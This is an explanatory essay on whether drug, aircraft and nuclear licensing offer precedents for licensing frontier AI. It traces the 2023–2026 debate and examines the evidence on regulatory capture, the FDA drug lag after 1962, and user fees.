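# Licensing in aviation, pharmaceuticals and nuclear power as precedents for frontier AI oversight

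## The dispute over licensing frontier AI, and the terms it uses

Licensing forbids an activity or product until a public authority permits it. In the United States, a company needs permission to sell a new medicine, put a new airliner design into service or build a nuclear power plant. Some researchers, executives and campaigners who worry about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) want a similar rule for frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability at the time. Developers would have to test these models for safety, and the government could block any that failed.

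Critics say such a rule would give a few officials and a few large companies control of a very powerful technology. Advocates reply that drugs, aircraft and reactors have needed government approval for decades in a country that still has elections, private firms and competition, so licensing AI need not end competition or liberal government either. That reply is a claim about history, which people on both sides have often addressed in only a sentence. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, complained that the comparison with drug regulation had so far rested on "vague metaphors".

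The precedents come from three federal agencies. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new drug. The FDA's *What We Do* lists its duties, which cover the safety and efficacy of drugs, biological products and medical devices, and the safety of the food supply. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves the design and manufacture of aircraft. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) writes safety rules for civilian nuclear activities, and licenses and inspects reactors and the users of radioactive materials. Congress created it in 1974 as an independent agency, according to the NRC, and the President appoints its five commissioners with the Senate's consent. Its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, was responsible for both developing and regulating nuclear activities.

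### The argument since 2023

The AI Now Institute traces proposals for an "FDA for AI" back to 2017. Andrew Tutt, an early proponent, compared complex drugs with algorithms whose workings outsiders cannot see. The idea reached a wider public in May 2023, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a Senate hearing for an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. Reason magazine reported that Altman called the Nuclear Regulatory Commission "a great analogy" for what AI needed.

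Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson answered within weeks in the R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* (June 2023). They warned that established companies that helped shape the first rules "would benefit from raising rivals' regulatory costs". They also doubted that a new agency would have anything to specialise in. The United States has never had a regulator for general-purpose technologies such as software or computers, and they argued that an agency with power over every use of AI would regulate the whole economy. This second objection applies less to a regulator that deals only with a handful of the most capable models.

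Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, took the charge further in July. He was criticising *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper published that month by 24 authors from universities, think tanks and companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. (Howard is thanked for feedback in its acknowledgements.) In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) argued that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool, such as a pen, a computer or an AI model, won't be used for harm. A company required to make its model safe can therefore only withhold the model from the public and offer a narrow service, such as a chatbot. People inside the company can still adapt the full version, study its internals and use it to build a better successor, so their lead grows. Licensing the development of frontier models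 then stops outsiders from catching up, because they need permission to build anything as good as the leaders already have. Howard called licensing "a potent centralization force" and foresaw an "undemocratic licensing board having the final say" over who may build the technology, which could make the board "the most powerful group in the world".

That argument begins by assuming a stricter standard than existing regulators apply. The FDA approves medicines with serious side effects, and people misuse approved drugs, so an AI regulator could also accept some risk. But the argument's conclusion does not depend on the standard, because whoever licenses model development can keep developers out by refusing them a licence.

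Howard would rather regulate risky uses of AI and hold people liable for the harm they do with it. Anderljung and colleagues think that rules for particular sectors have value but leave a gap, because a general-purpose model may turn out to have dangerous abilities that nobody expected, its users are hard to predict, and criminals do not follow rules written for hospitals or power companies. They are therefore interested in stopping dangerous models before release. They point out that governments already license many industries in which failures can do serious harm, including banks, airlines, drug makers and power companies. Firms in these industries generally need the government's permission to operate, and must then report to it and follow its safety rules. The white paper discusses a licence to deploy a model widely and perhaps another to develop it, since thieves can steal a model before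 its release. As a precedent for the development licence, it cites the special certificate that an experimental aircraft needs in the United States before anyone may test it.

Others have given the same reply with the same examples. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) calls the FAA, FDA and NRC approval rules "tested frameworks" for AI licensing. A Lawfare article argues that AI rules at several stages would not be unusual, since the FAA approves a new aeroplane before it flies and separate rules cover pilots, maintenance and passengers.

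A list of licensed industries shows that licensing can exist alongside private firms and elections, but not how many firms gave up, who gained influence over the regulator, or which products never appeared as a result of licensing. Anderljung and colleagues accept part of the criticism. A regulator with too few experts depends on companies for information, which can lead to capture, and even with enough experts "regulation can increase the power of incumbents". They suggest subsidies for smaller developers and a waiting period before officials may work for companies they regulated. They would also reserve licences for the highest-risk activities, and thought that licensing the AI systems of 2023 might be an excessive burden.

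Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, likened frontier models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs in a June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The essay asks for a power to block their release, with protection against "political favoritism". By then, critics of licensing had shifted their concern from companies towards presidents. Earlier in 2026, the Department of War had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel took this as a warning about licensing in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, an episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast. Patel argued that terms such as "autonomy risk" are so vague that a law built on them would give a would-be despot "a fully loaded bazooka". Officials could, in his example, call a model manipulative because it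 criticised the administration's tariffs. Patel granted that regulation could solve a real problem, since a developer that spends more on safety falls behind rivals that do not, but he did not know how to design a regulator that would resist the temptation to abuse its power.

### Kinds of licence

"Licensing" covers rules with quite different purposes, and much of the dispute depends on which kind of rule a speaker means. In the broad sense, the certificate for experimental aircraft and a permit to run a reactor are both licences.

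Approval regulation is licensing in which the developer must first run tests, and the regulator uses the results to permit or refuse the next step. New drugs are the standard example. A company tests a drug on animals, then on people in a series of trials, and submits the results to the FDA, which decides whether the company may sell it. Carpenter and Ezell stress that the testing and the veto strengthen each other. Because a company needs particular results to get permission, the agency can dictate how the company runs the tests. And because the agency usually wants more evidence than the company itself would need, companies test more than they otherwise would. Most of the cost therefore comes from the experiments rather than the agency's review, so a faster review removes only part of the burden.

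Safety certification is a finding that a product or operator meets safety standards, regardless of how many competitors it has. One example is the FAA's type certificate, which approves an aircraft design and allows a manufacturer to build many copies of it. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) describes the steps. The agency and the applicant settle which rules apply to the design and how the applicant will show compliance. Inspections and flight tests follow, and then the FAA issues the certificate. A separate production certificate covers the manufacturer's ability to build the aircraft to that design.

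Under economic entry licensing, a regulator decides whether to let a company into a market based on whether it thinks another supplier is needed. From 1938 to 1978 the Civil Aeronautics Board, a federal agency separate from the FAA, could refuse a safe airline a route because it judged the existing service sufficient. Keeping competitors out was part of the board's job. Safety regulation may also reduce competition, but as a side effect of the cost of meeting its standards. Evidence that the board's licences protected established airlines is therefore of little use in judging type certificates, and an AI law could contain either kind of rule.

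### Capture, political control and incumbent advantage

Critics also conflate three ways a licence can favour the powerful. One is regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the interests of the firms it regulates instead of the public's. An agency without its own specialists might adopt a safety test that the largest company wrote to suit its own product. Thierer and Chilson argue that all agencies drift this way, and that single-industry agencies are most at risk because regulator and industry share an interest in avoiding disruption. AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* also applies the term to lobbying for an AI licensing law. That is a stretch, since there was no AI regulator to capture yet, though companies that help write a law may well gain from it later.

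Political control is the direction of a regulator's decisions by elected or appointed officials outside it. In *Executive Order 14300* (2025), for example, President Donald Trump ordered the NRC to reorganise, rewrite its rules and decide on any new reactor within 18 months. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) gives the aim as speeding up licence applications and the adoption of new technology. Companies with pending applications may welcome such an order, so political control and capture can favour the same decisions. They still need different remedies. A waiting period before officials join the industry is a remedy for capture but does not restrain a president, and officials who are independent of the president can still defer to companies.

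Incumbent advantage, a benefit that a rule gives to established firms over new or smaller ones, can arise without improper influence. If every applicant has to pay for the same $10 million of tests, a company with billions in revenue can easily afford them, while a start-up may never apply. The AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* argues that Anthropic and OpenAI could absorb the costs of pre-release approval much more easily than a start-up could. A regulator can reduce the advantage by charging small firms less or by paying for their tests, but waiving the tests would sacrifice some safety.

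### The regulator's two errors

A regulator that rules on products before their release can approve a harmful one, or refuse or delay a good one. Both errors can kill, but deaths caused by a harmful product are easier to identify than deaths that a refused or delayed product would have prevented.

If an approved drug destroys a patient's liver, the victim can be identified, and relatives, reporters and members of Congress can ask who signed the approval. When a patient dies while a good drug for their disease is still awaiting approval, the disease appears to be the cause. Even years later, nobody can identify the patients whom the drug would have saved, because some would have died with it too. The loss shows up only in statistics, such as comparisons with a country that approved the drug earlier. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a 2026 sequel to Thierer and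 Chilson's article, calls these deaths an "invisible graveyard". Its main example is beta blockers, a class of heart and blood-pressure drugs that reached American patients later than European ones. Citing unnamed experts, it estimates that the delay led to thousands of deaths a year.

Officials who expect more blame for a harmful approval than for a needless delay have a reason to be too cautious. Let *p* be the probability that a product is harmful, *H* the harm it does if so, and *B* the benefit it brings otherwise. If harm and lost benefit are given equal weight, approval is worthwhile when (1 − *p*)*B* is greater than *pH*, or when *p* is below *B*/(*B* + *H*). Officials who give the harm *k* times as much weight as the lost benefit will approve only when *p* is below *B*/(*B* + *kH*). If *B* and *H* are equal, a *k* of 4 lowers the highest acceptable chance of harm from 50% to 20%.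 Officials seldom have to refuse outright, because they can ask for one more trial instead.

The same algebra also supports the case for AI licensing. If *H* is a catastrophe, even a small *p* justifies a refusal, so a regulator can refuse without being overly cautious.

The strength of the bias depends on who can see the harm and who complains. The victims of a plane crash can be identified from the passenger list, but a drug that raises the share of patients who have a heart attack from 2% to 3% leaves victims almost as hard to identify as those of a delay. People waiting for a treatment can also draw attention to themselves, as in 1988, when more than 1,000 AIDS patients and activists protested outside the FDA's headquarters for access to experimental drugs. Politicians can object to delays too. In his order (Federal Register, 2025), Trump accused the NRC of trying to protect Americans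 from "the most remote risks" without proper regard for the costs of doing so. By September 2026, the NRC's description of its own purpose in *Modern Regulation for a New Nuclear Era* included "enabling the deployment of nuclear power".

### Three questions for each precedent

Besides the regulator's staff, the people who gained control over the industry may have included politicians, or company employees where the agency let them do the checking.

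Counting firms before and after a law is not enough to show whom the rules kept out, because reactors and airliners would cost a great deal to develop even without a regulator. Cause and effect may also run the other way. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval regulation is feasible partly because an industry has few firms to watch. If so, some of the concentration came before licensing.

The same rule often both caused delays and improved safety. A trial requirement that holds back a useful drug for a year may also expose a dangerous one, so an estimate of its effects is incomplete unless it counts both the patients who waited and those who were spared harm.

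## Drug approval after 1962 and the drug lag debate

Researchers have tried harder with drug approval than with most licensing to count both the patients who waited for new drugs and the patients whom the delay protected. Most of their work concerns the Kefauver-Harris amendments, a 1962 law that required companies to prove that a new drug worked before selling it. Critics blame the law for a drug lag, which can mean either that medicines reached Americans later than patients abroad or that companies never developed them.

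### The 1938 Act and thalidomide

Until 1938 an American company could sell a new medicine without testing it. In 1937 one company dissolved sulfanilamide, a useful drug against infections, in diethylene glycol, a chemical relative of antifreeze. It tested the syrup for taste and colour but not for toxicity, as FDA historian John Swann recounts in the agency's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*. The syrup killed more than a hundred people in fifteen states, many of them children, according to Asimov Press' *Why the FDA Is Slow to Remove Drugs*.

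Congress responded with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938. A company had to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe, and could sell it after 60 days unless the agency objected. The FDA could not demand evidence that the drug worked. Seidman (1977), in *Protection or Overprotection in Drug Regulation?*, explains that officials still considered efficacy for lifesaving drugs, because some are too dangerous to call safe unless they do some good. Tests on people needed no permission, and in practice nobody supervised them.

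A German company introduced the sedative thalidomide in 1956, and it went on sale in more than 40 countries, partly as a remedy for morning sickness. In September 1960 a Cincinnati company applied to sell it in the United States. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer who had joined the FDA weeks before, thought the evidence looked more like testimonials than clinical research, and sent the application back within the 60-day deadline. The company complained to her superior, who supported her. After a British medical journal reported nerve damage in users in early 1961, she also asked for proof that the drug was safe in pregnancy. Late that year two doctors, one in Germany and one in Australia, independently linked thalidomide to babies born with stunted or missing limbs. Swann estimates that there were 8,000 to 10,000 cases worldwide.

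Some Americans took thalidomide anyway, because the company had given doctors more than 2.5 million "experimental" tablets. Seidman reports that about 20,000 patients received them from 1,200 doctors, who were not legally required to say the drug was experimental. At least 624 of the patients were pregnant, and ten had babies with deformities. Swann adds about seven American cases in which parents had brought the drug from abroad.

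Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959. He was mainly interested in high prices, but a former company executive remarked at them that some products did not work. Kefauver's 1961 bill met opposition from drug companies, the American Medical Association and members of his own party. In July 1962 he and his staff leaked the story of Kelsey's refusal to the Washington Post. Both houses unanimously passed a revised bill in October, with provisions that the FDA had drafted to prevent another thalidomide, according to the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* (2012).

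Kelsey had stopped thalidomide on safety grounds, using powers from the 1938 Act. A Cato Institute article quotes two drug researchers who believed that even the 1962 rules would not have kept the drug off the American market. According to the article, there is also no reason to think that the FDA would have refused it in the end. That may be overstated, since Kelsey was still waiting for evidence about its effects in pregnancy. But the delay protected Americans mainly by giving doctors abroad time to discover the harm, which works only if other countries use the drug first.

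### What the amendments added

The *Drug Amendments of 1962* required the FDA to refuse any drug that lacked "substantial evidence" of efficacy. The statute defined this as evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical investigations", conducted by qualified experts. A controlled study compares patients who take the drug with similar patients who take a placebo or an existing treatment. Without this comparison, a doctor cannot tell whether patients recovered because of the drug or would have recovered anyway.

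The amendments also ended automatic clearance. Under the 1938 Act, a company could sell a new drug if overworked officials failed to act on its application. After 1962, the company had to wait for the FDA's approval, so the same inaction kept the drug off the market. The agency had 180 days to approve the application or offer the company a hearing, but the two sides could agree to take longer.

The FDA gained control of human trials. It could require a company to submit animal test results first, have doctors personally supervise every patient, and keep records of the trial. Doctors had to tell patients that a drug was experimental and obtain their consent, unless they thought this was not feasible or not in the patient's interest.

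### From the laboratory to the approval decision

A company first tests a drug in the laboratory and on animals. It then files an investigational new drug application, which contains the results and its plan for testing the drug on people. Today the company may begin human trials 30 days after filing unless the FDA orders it to wait. The first human trials therefore still proceed by default, much as sales did under the 1938 Act.

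In Phase I, researchers give the drug to a few dozen people, usually healthy volunteers, to learn how the body handles it and what doses people can tolerate. In Phase II, they give it to up to a few hundred patients with the disease, to get the first real indication of whether it works and to help the company choose a dose. In Phase III, they enrol hundreds or thousands of patients, normally assign them at random to the drug or a comparison treatment, and often hide from both patients and doctors who is getting which.

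The company submits all the results in a new drug application, along with details of manufacturing and the proposed label. FDA staff examine the evidence, sometimes with advice from a committee of outside experts, and approve or refuse the drug for a specific disease and group of patients, called an indication. Doctors may still prescribe an approved drug for other uses.

Most drugs fail before approval. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, cite a survey of 15 large companies that had filed plans for human trials between 1963 and 1967. By April 1974 only 7.1% of those plans had led to an approved new drug. They also cite an estimate that in the 1950s about a third of the drugs that entered clinical tests reached the market.

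The amount of proof the FDA requires has changed over time. Its default was two successful trials. At the usual statistical threshold, a useless drug passes one trial by luck one time in 40, so it passes two independent trials only one time in 1,600. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 drugs work, and that each trial detects a working drug nine times in ten. Requiring one trial would let through 90 working drugs and about 22 useless ones, while requiring two would let through 81 working drugs and, on average, less than one useless one. In this example, the second trial screens out almost all the useless drugs that passed the first, but it also rejects nine working ones and makes every patient wait longer.

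In February 2026 two senior FDA officials announced that one trial with confirmatory evidence would become the default, according to Al-Faruque's *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (2026). Former officials criticised how the agency had developed and announced the policy. Draft guidance followed in June. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), the confirmatory evidence could come from trials of the drug in a related disease or trials of similar drugs. The draft also ties the statistical threshold to how likely the drug was to work before the trial, so the threshold may be stricter for a drug with a low chance of working and looser for one with strong supporting evidence.

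### Peltzman's estimate of the cost

Sam Peltzman, a Chicago economist, published a cost-benefit study of the amendments in 1973. He first had to estimate how many new drugs companies would have introduced without the law. As Grabowski and colleagues describe it, his model treated innovation as a response to demand. When pharmacies filled more prescriptions and patients spent more on doctors' services, companies introduced more drugs some time later. Peltzman fitted the model to data from 1948 to 1962, used it to predict introductions in later years, and took the law's effect to be the difference:

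effect of the law = actual introductions − predicted introductions

Peltzman counted new chemical entities, drugs whose active ingredient nobody had sold before. Companies introduced an average of 42 a year from 1951 to 1962 but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. His model did not predict this fall, and he attributed all of it to the 1962 amendments. This required assuming that nothing else affecting the supply of new drugs had changed in 1962.

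Peltzman put a dollar value on the loss using consumer surplus, the difference between the most that buyers would pay for something and what they actually pay. As Seidman outlines the reasoning, if advertising had tricked doctors into prescribing useless drugs before 1962, demand for a new drug should have fallen as they learned the truth. Peltzman compared demand soon after a drug's introduction with demand four years later and found little difference, so he concluded that useless drugs had wasted little money. He also found that initial demand for new drugs was lower after 1962 than before, which he attributed to the law's limits on advertising claims leaving doctors with less information. Someone who thought the old advertisements were misleading would call the same drop in demand a success. Peltzman's reading therefore depends on his earlier finding that doctors had not been overbuying,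 and on doctors being able to recognise a useless drug within four years.

He estimated that the amendments saved consumers about $100 million a year in spending on ineffective drugs. But he also estimated that they lost $300–400 million a year from fewer new drugs and less information, and another $50 million because weaker competition raised the prices of existing drugs. He put the net cost at about $250–350 million a year.

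Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic profile, described $300–400 million as the net cost of sickness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented. Seidman, however, says the figure measures consumer surplus. Peltzman made a separate, much more speculative comparison for deaths and illness, weighing occasional disasters like thalidomide against delays to major medical advances. He thought the safest conclusion was that the law had so far neither brought large safety benefits nor held back any extraordinary advance. He still suspected that Americans would be better off with faster approval and a higher risk of disasters.

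Senator Gaylord Nelson questioned Peltzman at a hearing in 1973 and repeatedly asked him to name one important drug that Britain had and the United States lacked. Peltzman mentioned two heart drugs but refused to argue their merits because he was not a pharmacologist. He also pointed out that much of the loss he estimated came from drugs that companies had never developed, which nobody could name. Nelson made a better point when he cited a drug that doctors often prescribed even though most experts thought they should hardly use it, which suggests that sales are a poor measure of medical value.

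### Wardell's comparison with Britain

In *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (1973), William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, compared the drugs that each country introduced from 1962 to 1971. Nearly four times as many became available only in Britain as only in the United States. His comparison assumes that the two countries' rules had been more alike before 1962. Britain began reviewing the safety of drugs before sale in 1963 but did not require formal proof of efficacy until 1971.

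Having more drugs available is not necessarily better for patients, so Wardell also examined the medical evidence and surveyed doctors. He concluded that most of the British drugs he examined should have been available in the United States. British doctors considered them important, while American doctors were mostly unaware of them. He judged the extra side effects in Britain to be small compared with the benefit of having effective drugs sooner. He proposed that the FDA release some drugs earlier, but only to doctors and hospitals equipped to monitor patients closely. Unlike Peltzman, he did not want to repeal the amendments.

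The two heart drugs that Peltzman had mentioned, the beta blockers practolol and oxprenolol, show how hard such judgments are. American doctors already had one beta blocker, propranolol, which the FDA argued was an adequate substitute. But some patients with asthma or heart failure could not take propranolol and could tolerate one of the other two. Seidman notes that more side effects of these two drugs came to light after British doctors had begun prescribing them. Practolol damaged some patients' eyes and abdominal lining, and its manufacturer withdrew the tablets in 1975. The delay thus deprived some American patients of a useful treatment and protected others from a harmful one.

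Wardell had more effect on the FDA than Peltzman did. In 1973 the agency told Nelson's committee that Americans had access to every significant drug of proven safety and efficacy. This claim was nearly circular, since the FDA itself decided what counted as proven. The following year Richard Crout, who ran the FDA's Bureau of Drugs, testified that some drugs available only abroad were potentially better, safer or more convenient. He called any lag in important drugs "an inevitable result" of the legal standards, but opposed repealing them.

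The law was not the only cause of delay. The FDA approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972, and staff members told Seidman that a single reviewer had blocked them. He distrusted whatever companies told him and thought that doctors already had enough drugs. FDA managers reorganised the division and moved some of its sceptics to other jobs. Associates of the consumer advocate Ralph Nader saw this as surrender to the industry. A government inquiry reported in 1977 that the managers had used improper and sometimes unlawful methods, but it did not find that drug companies dominated the agency. The managers, appointees of the Nixon administration, believed independently of the industry that approvals should be easier to get. The inquiry's account fits a change of policy at the top better than regulatory capture, even though companies benefited.

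Later comparisons also found a lag. Regulation's *Rx* (1979) extended Wardell's study to March 1979 in nine areas of medicine, and again found three to four times as many drugs available only in Britain as only in the United States. *The drug lag*, a 1989 update, counted 70 drugs available only in Britain between 1977 and 1987 and 54 available only in the United States. The gap in availability may therefore have narrowed, though the two studies may not have covered the same types of drug. Drugs still reached the United States an average of 1.9 years later in both halves of the decade from 1978 to 1987. The delay was 5.1 years for respiratory drugs and 0.8 years for drugs against infections. Grabowski and colleagues had suggested that such differences could arise because an antibiotic's effectiveness is easier to prove than a heart drug's.

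### Did the law cause the fall in new drugs?

FDA officials pointed out that new drug introductions had begun to fall before 1962. Peltzman knew this, and argued that the link between demand and new drugs had changed after the amendments. But his method could not show what had changed it. Thalidomide had frightened companies and doctors, and the economist Stanley Lebergott told Nelson's committee that companies would have tested fewer adventurous drugs even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing". Companies might also have used up the easiest discoveries during the 1950s, and better methods for detecting toxicity might have made testing more expensive under any law.

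Officials also noted that fewer new drugs were appearing in England, France and Germany. Grabowski and colleagues compared the United States with Britain to separate the effect of the American law from worldwide causes. They divided the number of new chemical entities discovered and introduced in each country by the industry's earlier research spending there. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, this measure of productivity fell in both countries, about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain.

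Their statistical model makes the same comparison year by year. Leaving out a separate trend for the years before 1960, it is:

log(*N*/*E*) = *a* − *bD* − 0.15*t*

Here *N* is the number of new drugs, *E* is research spending about five years earlier, and *t* is the number of years since 1960. *D* is 0 before 1962 and 1 from then on. The 0.15 is Britain's annual rate of decline, which they imposed on the American data to represent every cause except the American law. They estimated *b* at 0.85, which means the amendments multiplied the average research cost of a new drug by e^0.85, or about 2.3. Other versions of the model gave factors as low as 1.8. By these estimates, the law accounted for more than a third of the total increase in cost.

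The authors tried to avoid overstating the law's effect. They treated all of Britain's decline as unrelated to regulation, although Britain had tightened its own rules in 1963 and British companies also developed drugs for the American market. But switching *D* on for the whole of 1962 could exaggerate the effect, because President Kennedy did not sign the law until 10 October and the model attributes any fall earlier that year to it. If thalidomide made American companies more cautious than British ones, the model would wrongly attribute the effect of that caution to the law too. The authors thought such a difference unlikely, since the drug had been on sale in Britain.

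An earlier study by Martin Baily used only American data to try to separate the effect of regulation from that of the exhaustion of easy discoveries, and found that both mattered. When Grabowski and colleagues added five more years of data, the estimated effect of exhaustion almost disappeared. That instability is a good reason to prefer the comparison with Britain.

### Were the missing drugs any good?

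In 1973 the FDA argued that the number of important new drugs was what mattered, and that it had stayed about the same for 22 years. Peltzman replied that the choice of important drugs was subjective, and that an unpublished version of the FDA's own list showed a significant change. Grabowski and colleagues found that most academic lists showed a decline, and they also looked at sales. The 233 new chemical entities introduced from 1957 to 1961 had 20% of the prescription drug market at the end of that period, while the 76 introduced from 1967 to 1971 had 5.5%. If the missing drugs had been mostly failures, the market share of new drugs should have fallen much less than their number, but it fell slightly more. However, this comparison again treats sales as a measure of value, which Nelson had given a reason to doubt.

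A review of older drugs gives better evidence of what companies sold when they did not have to prove efficacy. The 1962 law extended the new standard to drugs that the FDA had cleared only for safety since 1938. The FDA asked the National Academy of Sciences to assess more than 3,400 of them and acted on the results through a process called the Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI). *The Drug Efficacy Study* (National Academies, 2013) describes how 180 specialists in thirty panels judged each claim for each drug separately, using company submissions, FDA files and medical journals. By 1984 the FDA had classified roughly 1,050 products as ineffective, close to a third of the total.

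Peltzman had put the share of ineffective drugs below 10% both before and after 1962, based on ratings by hospitals, state welfare agencies and the American Medical Association. The two results may be compatible, because he counted new chemical entities, while DESI also covered new combinations and versions of old drugs. Companies had introduced about seven of these for every new chemical entity before 1962, and introductions of both fell by more than 60% afterwards. Many of the products lost to this decline may therefore have been of little use, even if most new chemical entities worked. A DESI rating of "ineffective" also meant only that a product lacked substantial evidence of efficacy, so some products with that rating may have helped patients.

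DESI took far longer than anyone would tolerate for a new drug. The FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* lists a final decision in May 2026 on hormone tablets whose case dates from 1976. Several other cases are still open, including one on amphetamines, and companies may keep selling those drugs until the FDA decides. Delay, which hurts a company waiting for approval, therefore benefits one whose product is already on the market.

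### Longer reviews, costlier trials and drugs never attempted

People debating the drug lag often conflate three effects of approval rules. The FDA may take longer to review an application, trials may take more time and money, and a company may decide that a drug is not worth developing.

Review time is the easiest part of the delay to measure. According to estimates an economist obtained from the FDA, the average approval took seven months before 1962 and 27 months from 1967. Over roughly the same period, by Grabowski and colleagues' rough figures, the time from the first research spending to a drug's introduction rose from two and a half years to eight. Longer reviews account for only 20 months of that 66-month increase. Most of the added time therefore came before companies applied for approval, and faster review, which the FDA later funded with company fees, could not have reduced it.

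The evidence on trials is less clear. Seidman quotes figures from the drug company Parke-Davis, whose submission for a new drug ran to 430 pages in 1958 and about 72,000 in 1968. One estimate in Grabowski and colleagues puts the cost of developing a new chemical entity at $1.2 million in 1962 and $11.5 million in 1972. A 1985 Cato Institute article gives $24 million for 1976. The law did not cause all of this increase, since companies would have adopted some of the new safety tests anyway. The comparison with Britain gives a reasonable estimate of the law's share, but it includes everything that raised the research cost of each successful drug, including failures, so it cannot isolate the effect of trials. Wardell's comparisons cannot separate the causes either, since a drug may have arrived late because its review was slow, its trials took longer, or the company waited before applying.

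Drugs that nobody tried to develop are the hardest to count. Some are to be expected, because a company will not pay for trials if it cannot recover the cost from sales, and a treatment for a rare disease may never sell enough. Trials also use up patent protection. Hemphill and Sampat (2025), in *Patents, Innovation, and Competition in Pharmaceuticals*, give the example of a drug patented in 1970 whose trials ended in 1975, which left the company 12 of the patent's 17 years to sell without competition. In 1984, Congress restored part of the patent time lost to trials. Hemphill and Sampat think that lost innovation was arguably more important than the wait for approval.

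No study described here directly measures the loss of drugs that nobody attempted to develop. American drug companies increased their research spending several times over while the number of new drugs fell, so the law did not cause an immediate retreat from research. But another estimate, cited by Grabowski and colleagues, put the return on drug research at 22.8% in the early 1960s and 6.6% for drugs introduced between 1966 and 1972. Grabowski and colleagues thought that companies might still be adjusting. Peltzman's figure includes drugs that nobody attempted, but only as part of a total that also includes the worldwide decline, so it is probably too high.

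The least disputed part of the lag is the length of the delay for drugs that both countries eventually approved. The number of lives lost to the delay is far less certain, because it depends on how well each drug worked, how many patients had no good alternative and how many the drug would have harmed, and counting the missing drugs cannot settle it. Commentators have since begun to complain of a reverse lag, with new cancer drugs reaching Americans before Europeans. Irene Papanicolas, lead author of a study described by Brown University School of Public Health (2026), objected that "not all new medications are equally important from a medical standpoint". An economist on the staff of the 1970s inquiry into the FDA thought the available evidence could not support any firm judgment about the amendments' overall effect on consumers. Grabowski and colleagues later produced a better estimate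 of what the law added to the cost of a new drug, but did not estimate what the missing drugs would have been worth to patients.

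## Drug approval since 1992: user fees, faster reviews and charges of capture

During the 1980s patients joined economists and drug companies in complaining that the FDA was too slow. AIDS killed nearly everyone who developed it, and until 1987 doctors had no approved drug against the virus. The agency showed that it could act quickly when it reviewed the first one, AZT. Researchers stopped a trial in September 1986 after 19 patients on the placebo and one on AZT had died, and the FDA approved the drug the following March, 107 days after receiving the application.

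Activists wanted the same urgency for other drugs, and access before approval for patients who could not wait. *Unproven stem cell–based interventions and achieving a compromise policy* describes the FDA's concessions. In 1987 the agency set up a formal way for patients to get experimental drugs outside trials, and in 1988 it began a fast track for drugs against diseases such as AIDS. According to *Fighting an Epidemic in Political Context*, the activists' confrontations with officials cut two or more years from the approval process and won patients places on agencies' decision-making bodies.

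In 1992 the FDA issued regulations for accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease before showing that patients live longer or feel better. The company can instead show an effect on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as tumour size that is reasonably likely to predict such a benefit. *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications* explains that the company must then run a confirmatory trial, and that the FDA may withdraw the drug if that trial fails.

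Surrogate measures were useful in approving HIV drugs, but they could also mislead. In Concorde, a European trial, people without symptoms who took AZT early had more of the immune cells that the virus destroys, but after three years they were no more likely to be alive than people who had waited. A few years later, the FDA used similar measurements to approve the protease inhibitors, one of them in 42 days. Combined with older drugs, protease inhibitors helped cut the American death rate from AIDS by almost half between 1996 and 1997.

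### How the fees and deadlines work

Drug companies complained that finished applications sat in a queue because the FDA had too few reviewers. They had opposed earlier proposals for fees, fearing that the government would cut the agency's tax funding by the same amount. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 met that objection by requiring that fees add to tax funding rather than replace it. Companies would pay towards the review of their drugs, and the FDA would commit to deadlines.

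The FDA now aims to act on 90% of standard applications for drugs with new active ingredients within ten months of accepting them for review, and on 90% of priority applications within six months. Acting means approving the drug or sending the company a list of problems with the application. Even if the FDA misses a deadline, the drug stays off the market until the agency approves it.

The FDA charges $4,600,753 for an application with clinical data in the financial year that began in October 2026, up from $100,000 in 1993, according to its *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*. Companies also pay $416,857 a year for each approved product. Drugs for rare diseases are exempt from the application fee, and a small company can ask the FDA to waive it for its first application. Fees covered $1.36 billion of the $1.76 billion the agency spent reviewing drugs in the year to September 2025, or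 77%, according to the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress*. In 1993 the share was 7%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2024). The share could grow this much because the law only requires tax-funded spending on drug review to stay at or above its 1997 level, adjusted for inflation, while total fees rise with inflation, workload and each new set of commitments.

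The FDA earns almost nothing extra by approving a drug, although critics who allege capture usually start from these figures. Congress uses a formula to set the total fee revenue, and the agency divides it among the companies. An applicant pays before the review begins and gets no refund if the FDA refuses the drug. Approval adds one more product subject to annual fees, which mostly lowers what other companies owe.

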